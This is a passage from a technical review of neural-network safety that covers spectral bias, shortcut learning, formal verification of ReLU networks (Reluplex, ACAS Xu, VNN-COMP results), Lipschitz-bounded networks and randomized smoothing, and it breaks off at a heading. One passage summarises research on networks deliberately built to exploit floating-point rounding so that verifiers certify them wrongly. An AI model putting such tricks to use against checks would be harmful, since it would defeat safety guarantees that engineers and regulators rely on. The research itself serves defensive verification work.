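Evidence that spectral bias threatens safety is weaker than the evidence for compositional opacity or the lack of certified robustness. Researchers have measured the bias many times, but mostly on curves, small images and simulated physics. The bias can even help, as it did when a network trained by Rahaman and colleagues learned the true digits before the noise.

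The most obvious worry is that networks learn sharp boundaries slowly. A sum of waves that stays between −1 and 1 and has no frequency above F has a slope of at most 2πF. If the score must switch from −1 to 1 within a thousandth of the input range, the slope must reach 2,000, so the sum needs frequencies of at least 318. By the 1/k² rule, a wave of that frequency takes about 100,000 times as long to learn as one of frequency 1.

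This calculation applies to a network that has to reproduce the jump itself. A classifier needs only the right sign, so a gently sloping score is enough if it crosses zero in the right place. A thin strip of encounters that need a different answer from those around it is more dangerous, because a smooth fit averages the strip with its surroundings and gives the surrounding answer. The idea that this happens in deployed collision-avoidance systems is a conjecture. Christensen and colleagues attribute errors in their networks to angles that wrap around from 360 degrees to 0, so those errors are not direct evidence of spectral bias.

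The second worry is that networks may miss small-scale signals. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that networks used in place of physical simulations learned the low-frequency parts of solutions well but underfitted the high-frequency parts. For one of the three equations, however, the frequencies were too similar for spectral bias to explain the errors. Gaps in the training data add to the problem. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) found that a network fills them with a low-frequency curve.

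Spectral bias concerns response frequency. These experiments do not show that it causes a landing network to overlook details with a high image frequency, such as a small vehicle on the runway.

The evidence is better for shortcuts, which are simple cues that happen to go with the right answer in the training data. Teney and colleagues placed a band of colour beside images of handwritten digits and trained networks to predict a number that rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour. Either cue was enough to do well in training. They adjusted each network's preference for simple functions by scaling the inputs to its activation functions. Networks with a strong preference relied on the colour. Weakening the preference made the networks better at using the digit, but weakening it too far reduced their accuracy again.

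This experiment supports a causal claim, because when the researchers changed the bias, the cue the network relied on also changed. However, the networks had only two layers, and the colour was designed to be simpler than the digit. It is unknown whether a landing network would rely on a car park rather than a runway for the same reason, since neither is obviously the simpler cue.

Training accuracy does not reveal the problem. In another task from the same study, networks had to add up several whole numbers, divide by a fixed number and report whether the remainder was small. Dividing by a smaller number makes the right answer alternate faster as the sum grows. When the answer alternated quickly, ReLU networks could reach perfect accuracy on the training examples but failed on new ones.

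### A mixed effect on interpretation

Spectral bias can distort an explanation when the explanation is a neural network. In a neural additive model, for example, a small network learns the curve for each input. If a patient's risk jumps at a certain blood pressure, an undertrained curve will show a gradual rise, and a doctor may mistake that gradual rise for a medical fact. The same can happen when engineers train a simpler network to imitate a complicated one. Ganguli and Constantinescu add that replacing a deep network with a kernel works badly on tasks built up in many steps, where an explanation would be most welcome.

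Smooth functions are easier to describe. A repeating curve with whole-number frequencies up to 3 takes seven numbers to specify: a constant, plus the strengths of a sine and a cosine at each frequency. With frequencies up to 300, it takes 601. Teney and colleagues found that lower-frequency functions also compressed into less data in random networks. Spectral bias therefore probably makes trained networks easier to interpret on the whole, though an easily described network may still have learned the wrong function.

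### Ways to learn fine detail

Removing the bias completely does not solve the problem. Teney and colleagues built a network with no bias towards any frequency. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. They could train it but found it "practically useless". The practical remedies instead shift the bias towards higher frequencies.

Tancik and colleagues change the input. Instead of x, the network receives its Fourier features:

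(cos 2πb₁x, sin 2πb₁x, cos 2πb₂x, sin 2πb₂x, …)

Each pair of numbers is a point on a circle, and b is the number of times the point goes around the circle as x rises from 0 to 1. With b = 10, two inputs that differ by 0.01 are 36 degrees apart on the circle. The network no longer treats them as nearly identical, so their kernel entry falls. If the entry for the two encounters above fell from 0.4995 to 0.25, the smaller eigenvalue would rise from 0.001 to 0.2505, and the hundredfold reduction would take about 18 time units instead of 4,605.

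The frequencies need to be chosen carefully. Tancik and colleagues trained networks on 32 points from a curve and tested them on the points in between. Giving more weight to high frequencies kept lowering the training error, but the test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. Beyond that setting, the networks fitted the training points but were inaccurate between them.

*Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues, 2020) instead changes the activation function, replacing ReLU with a sine in every hidden layer. When both kinds of network were trained to reproduce a short video, the sine network's squared error was about a third of the ReLU network's, a difference of about 5 decibels. The method works well only with carefully chosen starting weights, including a factor of 30 in the first layer.

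Carvalho, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *A ZeNN Architecture to Avoid the Gaussian Trap*, number the neurons in a layer. They multiply the input to neuron j by j and divide the neuron's output by a power of j, so later neurons handle finer detail but contribute less.

In *Spectral Gating Networks*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary activation function and add waves to it:

output = ordinary activation + gate × waves

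The gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each neuron. The waves start out very weak, so the network initially trains like an ordinary one. In a comparison of designs, the gated network raised accuracy from 78.5% to 81.5% with about 10% more weights. A spline-based Kolmogorov–Arnold network reached 79.2% with 3.5 times as many weights as the ordinary network. The gated network also ran up to 11.7 times as fast as spline-based designs. These gains are only indirect evidence that the gate corrected spectral bias, because accuracy does not show which frequencies a network has learned.

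Training can adjust one short piece of a spline without disturbing the rest, which might help networks that use splines avoid the bias toward smooth patterns. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that the bias returns when successive inputs resemble each other. This could matter for a control system, which may read the same sensors many times a second.

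Most of the large gains occur on problems with very few inputs. In a typical test, the network predicts a pixel's colour from its position. Lazzari and Liu found that an ordinary network often applies the same linear formula to a whole region of neighbouring positions. If the colours alternate within that region, the training examples push the weights in opposite directions. Fourier features spread the positions over different regions.

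A collision-avoidance network, which takes a handful of distances and angles, is a better candidate than a landing network, which receives the colours of all the pixels at once. Replacing an angle with its cosine and sine would also place 359 degrees close to 0.

### The cost in robustness

Fourier features help because they magnify small differences between inputs, but this can also weaken a robustness guarantee. When x moves by a small distance d, the point (cos 2πbx, sin 2πbx) moves 2πb × d around its circle. The map's Lipschitz constant is therefore 2πb, or about 63 for b = 10. If the rest of the network has a Lipschitz constant of M, the best bound these two constants give for the whole network is about 63M.

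Suppose the winning score leads the runner-up by 1, and that lead changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the network's input. If the input is x itself, the answer cannot change while x moves by less than 1. If the input is the pair of Fourier features with b = 10, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same only while x moves by less than 1/63, or about 0.016, because the features can change about 63 times as fast as x. With all the whole-number frequencies from 1 to 10, that ratio is 2π√(1² + 2² + … + 10²), or about 123, and the guaranteed distance is about 0.008. The factor of 30 in the sine network has a similar effect, because it multiplies the bound on how fast the first layer's output can change by 30.

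These figures are worst cases, and the network can be more stable if later layers give the high-frequency inputs little weight. The design of Carvalho and colleagues limits the problem in a similar way. If the outputs are divided by j², neuron 10 contributes at most a tenth as much slope as neuron 1 with the same weights. But the network then needs larger weights to reproduce strong fine detail, and these increase the slope again.

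Some weakening of the guarantee is unavoidable. If the correct function contains a strong wave of frequency 10, any network that reproduces it must be steep, with or without Fourier features. Rahaman and colleagues saw this in ordinary networks, whose layers could stretch the input more as the networks fitted higher frequencies. If the correct function is smooth, however, using Fourier features weakens the guarantee with no benefit.

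Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, finds that low-frequency image signals are generally more robust but cannot give high classification accuracy on their own. Luo also notes that the energy of natural images falls steeply as image frequency rises. A disturbance that is equally strong at all frequencies therefore obscures fine detail first. If the energy falls as 1/f², the signal at frequency 10 is a hundred times weaker relative to the disturbance than at frequency 1. In the landing example, a distant runway less than ten pixels wide would largely disappear if a filter removed the fine detail.

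Accuracy and stability may still be compatible near the images that matter. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that when changes to training improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, the resulting functions tended to have higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples. Such a network would be steep between classes and fairly flat around each photograph. Its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, so it would not show this local flatness. An engineer would need a guarantee calculated for the neighbourhood of a particular photograph.

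## How hard is it to prove that a trained network is robust?

An engineer who wants a guarantee for the neighbourhood of one photograph can state it exactly. Let fᵢ(x) be the network's score for class i on photograph x, and let y be the correct class. The network is robust at x for changes of size ε if

f_y(x′) − fᵢ(x′) > 0 for every other class i and every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε

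The smallest value of the left side is the worst-case margin. If it is positive, no adversarial example exists within that distance. The landing network outputs positions instead of classes, so its condition could be that no corner moves by more than two pixels.

Attack programs search for an x′ that breaks the condition, usually by following the slope of the margin downhill. Finding one shows that the condition fails, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that it holds, because the search may have missed one. A verifier has to cover every x′. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it also settles every question, given enough time. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown". A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound, so the difficulty is in settling many questions in a reasonable time while remaining sound.

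### Two settings for every ReLU

If an engineer knew which ReLUs were on, the network would reduce to one linear formula. Linear programming, a standard fast method for optimising such formulas, could then find the worst-case margin. Some ReLUs are stable, meaning their input keeps the same sign throughout the neighbourhood. The others may be on or off, so k unstable ReLUs have up to 2ᵏ combinations of settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when k is 300.

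Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is therefore NP-hard, but a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it once. The logic gates from the second section explain the hardness. Those gates need inputs of exactly 0 or 1, while a verifier must also consider every value in between, but one more ReLU per input lets the network flag those values. The function x − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them, so the network can output it as the flag. If the property concerns only inputs that raise no flag, a counterexample exists exactly when the logical formula can be true.

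### Proofs about collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues nevertheless obtained proofs about networks intended for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes and explored replacing it with 45 networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side.

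The verifier, called Reluplex, avoids most of the combinations by delaying the choice between "on" and "off" for each ReLU. It starts with values that satisfy the network's linear equations but may violate some ReLUs, for example by pairing an input of −2 with an output of 0.5. It repairs these violations one at a time, and considers "on" and "off" separately only for a ReLU that has needed repair five times. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs this way was often enough to settle the rest.

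The team checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on dozens. Of 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. For 42 networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. For one of these networks, they proved that the advice is "strong right" whenever an aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs leave the advice unchanged. The property that took longest to check required about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks.

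Almost all the counterexamples concerned one property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This property turned out to be too strict. The team later judged violations of it acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

Each proof covers a continuous range of encounters, which the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier tests could not do. But the properties concern single pieces of advice, so the proofs do not show that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision.

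### Bounding the output

It is often faster to calculate a range that must contain the output. Consider this function for x between −1 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

The claim to prove is that f never exceeds 1. This is true because f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0 and then stays at 1.

Interval arithmetic keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is too high to prove the claim. ReLU(x + 1) is 2 only at x = 1, and ReLU(x) is 0 only when x is not positive, but interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

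Bound propagation keeps x in the calculation by trapping each ReLU between straight lines. The first ReLU is stable and equals x + 1. The second is unstable. For an input that ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u,

s × x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l), for any slope s from 0 to 1

Since f subtracts ReLU(x), an upper bound on f needs the lower line:

f(x) ≤ x + 1 − s × x = 1 + (1 − s)x ≤ 2 − s

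A slope of 0 gives a bound of 2, which is no better than interval arithmetic. A slope of 1 gives a bound of 1, which proves the claim. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so a program can try many and keep the best. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights.

In a deep network, the program substitutes such lines layer by layer until the bound depends only on the input. Each substitution can loosen the bound. For the small network from the first section, with both inputs between −1 and 1, Kwiatkowska and Zhang calculate an upper bound of 7 for z₃, although z₃ never exceeds 6.

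If no slopes give a good enough bound, the program can split the problem into cases. Splitting f at x = 0 removes the need for a lower line:

- If x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is 0, so f(x) = x + 1, which is at most 1.
- If x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is x, so f(x) = 1.

Branch and bound repeatedly splits the problem into cases. It computes bounds for each case and splits further only those whose bounds are too loose to decide whether the network is robust. After enough splits, every ReLU is stable and the bound is exact, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. However, the number of cases can double with each further ReLU, so the running time can still grow exponentially.

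### The limit of treating neurons separately

Better slopes cannot always close the gap. For example, the function g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/2) has a maximum of 1/2 on the same range. At x = 1/2, the upper line allows the first ReLU to be as high as 3/4, while the second ReLU is 0. A verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately must therefore allow a difference of 3/4, even with the tightest possible lines, so it could not prove that g stays below 0.6, although this is true.

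Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that a large family of fast verifiers has this limit. They then spent more than 22 years of processor time computing the best result that any member of the family could achieve. One of their networks classified handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, after training on adversarial examples. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1:

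- An attack showed that the network was not robust on at least 15.9% of test images.
- An exact solver with a one-hour limit showed that it was not robust on at most 34.4%.
- The best possible verifier in the family failed to certify 61.6%.
- A faster member of the family failed to certify 71.3%.

At least 27% of the images were therefore robust but impossible for any verifier in the family to verify. For a network of the same size trained to be easy to verify, the best verifier failed on 17.2% of images, close to the 14.5% that were actually not robust. The limit matters much less if engineers plan for verification before training. They can also build networks with a restricted Lipschitz constant, or average a network's answers over random noise.

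Case splitting avoids the limit. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs in g are off and g is 0. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x, and a lower bound of slope 1 on the second gives g ≤ x − (x − 1/2) = 1/2. Another remedy is to bound several neurons together, which for g would capture that the two ReLUs never differ by more than 1/2. The online guide *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* lists k-ReLU and PRIMA as methods of this kind. It also describes semidefinite methods, which use quadratic constraints and can take time proportional to the sixth power of the problem's size, so that doubling the size would multiply the time by 64.

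*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats neurons one at a time, but considers a neuron's individual inputs rather than only their weighted sum. Its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible verifier in the family that Salman and colleagues studied.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on the same problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 sets. Each problem combines a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

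α,β-CROWN came first in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers created it in two months using an AI coding tool, mostly running the model Claude Opus 4.8. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

The results of α,β-CROWN on six of the sets show how much the difficulty varies:

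| Problem set | Weights per network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
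| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The collision-avoidance set contains the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote. Three tools now solve every problem in it within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network has 138 million weights, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights and were much harder to verify, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range. On traffic signs, no tool proved any network robust around any test image.

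Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. That result calls for caution because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The designers of this set had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

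The overall figure of 94% also depends on which problems were included. Nearly a third of them concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the figure falls to 91%. Designers also removed easy problems from some sets. The percentage therefore doesn't predict how often a verifier would succeed on an engineer's own network.

One set of problems uses six image classifiers that its designer trained to be easy to verify. The designer ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 5% of the 60,000 problems overall and on 14% for the worst network. The competition used 60 of these problems, deliberately including many hard ones, and α,β-CROWN left 22 unsolved.

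### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but real networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Adding 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000 therefore gives 0, but adding the two large numbers first and then the 1 gives 1. Different processors and programs may add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs.

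Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully guarantee their verifier's results because of rounding in its calculations. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that a verifier offers no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or weights if it ignores rounding. It suggests modelling the rounding correctly or using networks that calculate with whole numbers.

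Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can account for its own rounding and correctly bound a network's exact output, yet still be wrong about the output on the machine that runs the network. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and exploit the difference, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that bounding the deployed network's output takes much more computation than bounding the exact output.

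These networks were deliberately built to deceive, and training is unlikely to produce such a switch by accident. If a network was trained honestly, a proof with a comfortable margin should usually hold despite rounding errors. An engineer who buys a network from a supplier has less reason to assume it was trained honestly.

The competition's organisers faced a related problem with borderline counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with such an input, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must be exactly within the range, and the organisers run it on a fixed version of one program. If the output misses the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the organisers do not use that result to penalise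 a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that no rule can classify such cases independently of the software that runs the network.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. Two of the 2026 sets test for them, one with logic puzzles whose answers the designer knows and the other with counterexamples hidden from standard attacks. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN received one and Vibecheck none. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

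### What should the proof be about?

A verifier can only prove properties that people can write as formulas. The condition that no pixel changes by more than 1/255 is easy to write this way. Proving that a network recognises every pedestrian would require a formula that describes all images containing a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write one.

The problem is smaller when the inputs are physical quantities. "Near and approaching from the left" is a range of distances and angles, so the proofs about ACAS Xu concern recognisable encounters. The 2026 competition also included control tasks with two to six such quantities. Each task combined the controller, a model of how the system moves and a safety condition into one network. The goal was to prove that the system stays within a safe set of states when it starts from any state in that set, or to find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved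 all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The property proved is close to a real safety requirement, but the proof depends on the accuracy of the model of motion.

VNN-LIB 2.0, a newer format for writing properties, can also express properties that compare several runs of a network. One example is monotonicity, which requires an output to move in only one direction as an input rises. Five tools competed on 50 monotonicity problems about the ACAS Xu networks, and four of them found counterexamples to all 50.

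For images, a proof that allows each pixel to change slightly covers very little of what a camera will see. Two frames of the same runway taken a moment apart are likely to differ by more than 1/255 at many pixels, so a proof about one frame would not apply to the next. One set of problems in the competition replaces pixel changes with camera movements. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another set tests whether an object detector still finds the same object after small pixel changes, and α,β-CROWN proved that it does in 66 of 72 problems. This task is closer to recognising pedestrians, but each proof still starts from one particular image.

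To verify a sentence classifier, the designers turned each sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space, then asked for a proof about the smallest box containing them. The box contains other points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be impossible in practice.

The most ambitious image properties use one network, the generator, to draw pictures for another. In one set, the generator draws a road scene from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The other network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property requires this estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of these 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one unsolved. A single proof can cover pictures that differ greatly in their pixels, but only pictures that the generator can draw.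 A counterexample is ambiguous, because the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

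## Can a network be built so that its robustness is guaranteed?

A verifier must search a finished network for a proof about each image. Engineers can avoid this search by building a network whose Lipschitz constant they know in advance. The guarantee for an image then follows from the scores the network computes for it, with almost no extra computation.

### From a known constant to a safe distance

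Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores, using Euclidean distance: square the change in every number, add up the squares and take the square root. For the answer to change, the runner-up has to catch up with the top score. If moving the input a distance d lowers the top score by a and raises the runner-up by b, a² + b² can be at most (L × d)². The sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, which gives √2 × L × d. The answer therefore cannot change within this distance:

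certified radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (L × √2)

The small network from the first section gives scores of 6 and −12 for the input (2, 1), a lead of 18. Its three sets of weights can stretch a change by factors of at most 1.41, 3.62 and 2.41, and ReLU never stretches a change, so L is at most the product, 12.35. The certified radius is 18 / (12.35 × 1.41), or 1.03. The nearest input that makes the two scores equal is (0, 0), which is 2.24 away, so the certificate is correct but covers less than half of the safe distance.

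### Why ordinary networks get tiny certificates

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a tolerable bound for three layers but one too loose to be useful for many. If each of 20 layers can double a change in its input, the product is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A lead of 10 for the top class's score over the runner-up's then gives a certified radius of about 0.000007.

The product of the layers' constants is often far higher than the network's true constant because it assumes that every layer amplifies the same change by the maximum amount. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*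 (2025) notes, so researchers look for tighter bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) bounds the constant only near the input, and its certified radii were on average 6.14 times those from a trivial bound.

A better estimate cannot help if the network really is steep. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. ResNet-56, a standard classifier, gives the right class a lead of 10.2, but the lead disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose constant is at most 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24, which implies a lead of only 0.34 by the formula above. Its lead is a thirtieth of ResNet-56's, but its guarantee extends more than three times as far as the distance at which ResNet-56 fails.

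### Layers that preserve length

Most 1-Lipschitz networks rely on orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every change to their input, as a rotation does. The first layer of the small network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Dividing both outputs by √2 makes the layer orthogonal. The input (2, 1) then becomes (2.12, 0.71), and both vectors have a length of 2.24. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 1 no matter how many orthogonal layers are stacked.

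An ordinary training step would stop the weights from being orthogonal. Penalizing departures from orthogonality keeps them close to orthogonal but gives no strict bound. A stricter method trains other numbers and uses a formula to calculate an orthogonal layer from them. For example, a rotation of two inputs needs only one number, the angle. Every angle gives an orthogonal layer, so training can change it freely. The LipNeXt network (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses another method, in which each training step moves the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices.

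ReLU is a poor fit for such a network because it can shrink differences and so reduce the lead. Many designs instead use functions that preserve length better, such as taking absolute values or sorting numbers within small groups. ReLU is still usable in principle. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, provided each layer adds its input to its output. Nobody knows whether this holds for several outputs.

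Knowing a network's Lipschitz constant L does not ensure a useful guarantee, because a 1-Lipschitz network trained in the usual way may have certified radii that are valid but close to zero. Designers therefore change the loss function to penalise any lead over the runner-up class that is smaller than L × √2 × the radius they want.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing puts no restriction on the network's layers. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a noisy copy gets the most common answer and the runner-up. Then

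certified radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 2.33 for 0.99, 0 for 0.5 and −2.33 for 0.01. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the 1% of noisy copies that get the other answer, where they all lie beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations (a distance of 1.16) from the image. Moving the image to that boundary puts half of its noisy copies on the far side, and the vote is tied. In any other arrangement, the image has to move farther to tie the vote.

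Engineers cannot calculate these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so they estimate them from a sample. A common choice is 100,000 noisy copies, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the resulting certificate is wrong. Even if the network classifies every copy the same way, this shows only that p₁ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. The sampling is also slow. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard ImageNet classifier takes 4.62 milliseconds per image. At that speed, 100,000 runs in sequence take 7.7 minutes, while the jet in the first section crosses its whole approach domain in about 80 seconds.

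Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. But when all the noisy copies agree, tripling their number reduces the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion for the same radius. The larger obstacle is the computing needed for each frame.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. The guarantee holds only where that choice stays the same, so the final radius is the smaller of the radius for the noise choice and the radius for the answer, and the chances of error in the two add up. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 16% to 20% more images than earlier methods of this kind at radii from 0.5 to 1, and took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

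*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by calculating the effect of the noise with a formula that treats the network as linear near the image. A strict guarantee would also need a limit on the error of that approximation.

### How accurate certified networks are in 2026

Lipschitz-bounded networks and smoothing give the best certified results for Euclidean distance, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). LipNeXt is a recent Lipschitz-bounded network. Dhar and colleagues' HyCAS combines both approaches by adding random noise inside a network whose layers have bounded Lipschitz constants. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius.

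| Network | Images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Radius | Certified robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| The same network | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| HyCAS, noise 0.25 | CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 0.25 | 70.1% |
| HyCAS, noise 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 1 | 36.8% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights, trained for radius 0.14 | ImageNet | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
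| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights, trained for radius 1 | ImageNet | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |
| HyCAS, noise 0.25 | ImageNet | 72.3% | 0.25 | 63.9% |
| HyCAS, noise 0.5 | ImageNet | 69.2% | 1 | 41.1% |

A LipNeXt network with one billion weights was about one percentage point behind the larger one on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the LipNeXt network in the table also trained on generated images.

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a change of 0.14 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 0.0025, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Even so, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at this radius is 11 percentage points below its accuracy on unaltered images, which is about 3 points below that of the strong ordinary network in the fourth section.

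HyCAS has much higher figures on ImageNet, but they deserve caution because its published algorithm returns the larger of two certificates, one for the majority vote over noisy images and one for the network without input noise. A system that switches between these two classifiers might use one for the original image and the other for a slightly altered image, and neither certificate guarantees that the two agree. Sun and colleagues avoid this gap by taking the smaller radius.

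Dhar and colleagues also write that a stack of blocks, each with a constant of at most 2, has a constant of at most 2. But by the product rule, the constant for ten such blocks can reach 1,024. Their algorithm rescales the last layer to bring the bound back to 2. This rescaling is sound if the bound for the whole stack is sound, but it shrinks the lead by the same factor as the bound.

One of their comparison figures is also odd. With noise of 0.25, their plain smoothed classifier certifies 48.7% of ImageNet images at radius 0.25 and none at 0.5, although the formula allows radii up to about 0.95. They tested only every hundredth ImageNet image, and each run took about 15 times as long as one of the standard network. LipNeXt's results are therefore a better guide to the tradeoffs of a strict guarantee today.

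### Why transformers are harder to certify

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each position's content with a weighted average over all positions, and the weights depend on products of the positions' contents.

Suppose three positions hold the numbers 0, s and −s, and each position weights every position, including itself, in proportion to the exponential of the product of their two numbers. For the first position, every product is 0, so it weights all three numbers equally and outputs their average, 0. If its own number rises slightly above 0, weight moves from −s to s, and the output rises (1 + 2s²)/3 times as fast as the input. That factor is 67 when s is 10 and about 6,700 when s is 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no single constant bounds the factor for every input.

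Because pixel values are bounded, an image network's Lipschitz constant over its possible inputs may be finite, but it can still be too large to be useful. Designers can make attention Lipschitz by comparing positions using the distance between their vectors instead of a dot product. Brau and colleagues note that the resulting bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt avoids attention and instead moves some of the numbers at each position to neighbouring positions, which preserves their overall norm.

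Transformers can still be certified. Smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works on any classifier, including a transformer, and verifiers have proved robustness for some small transformers.

### A certifier that was wrong

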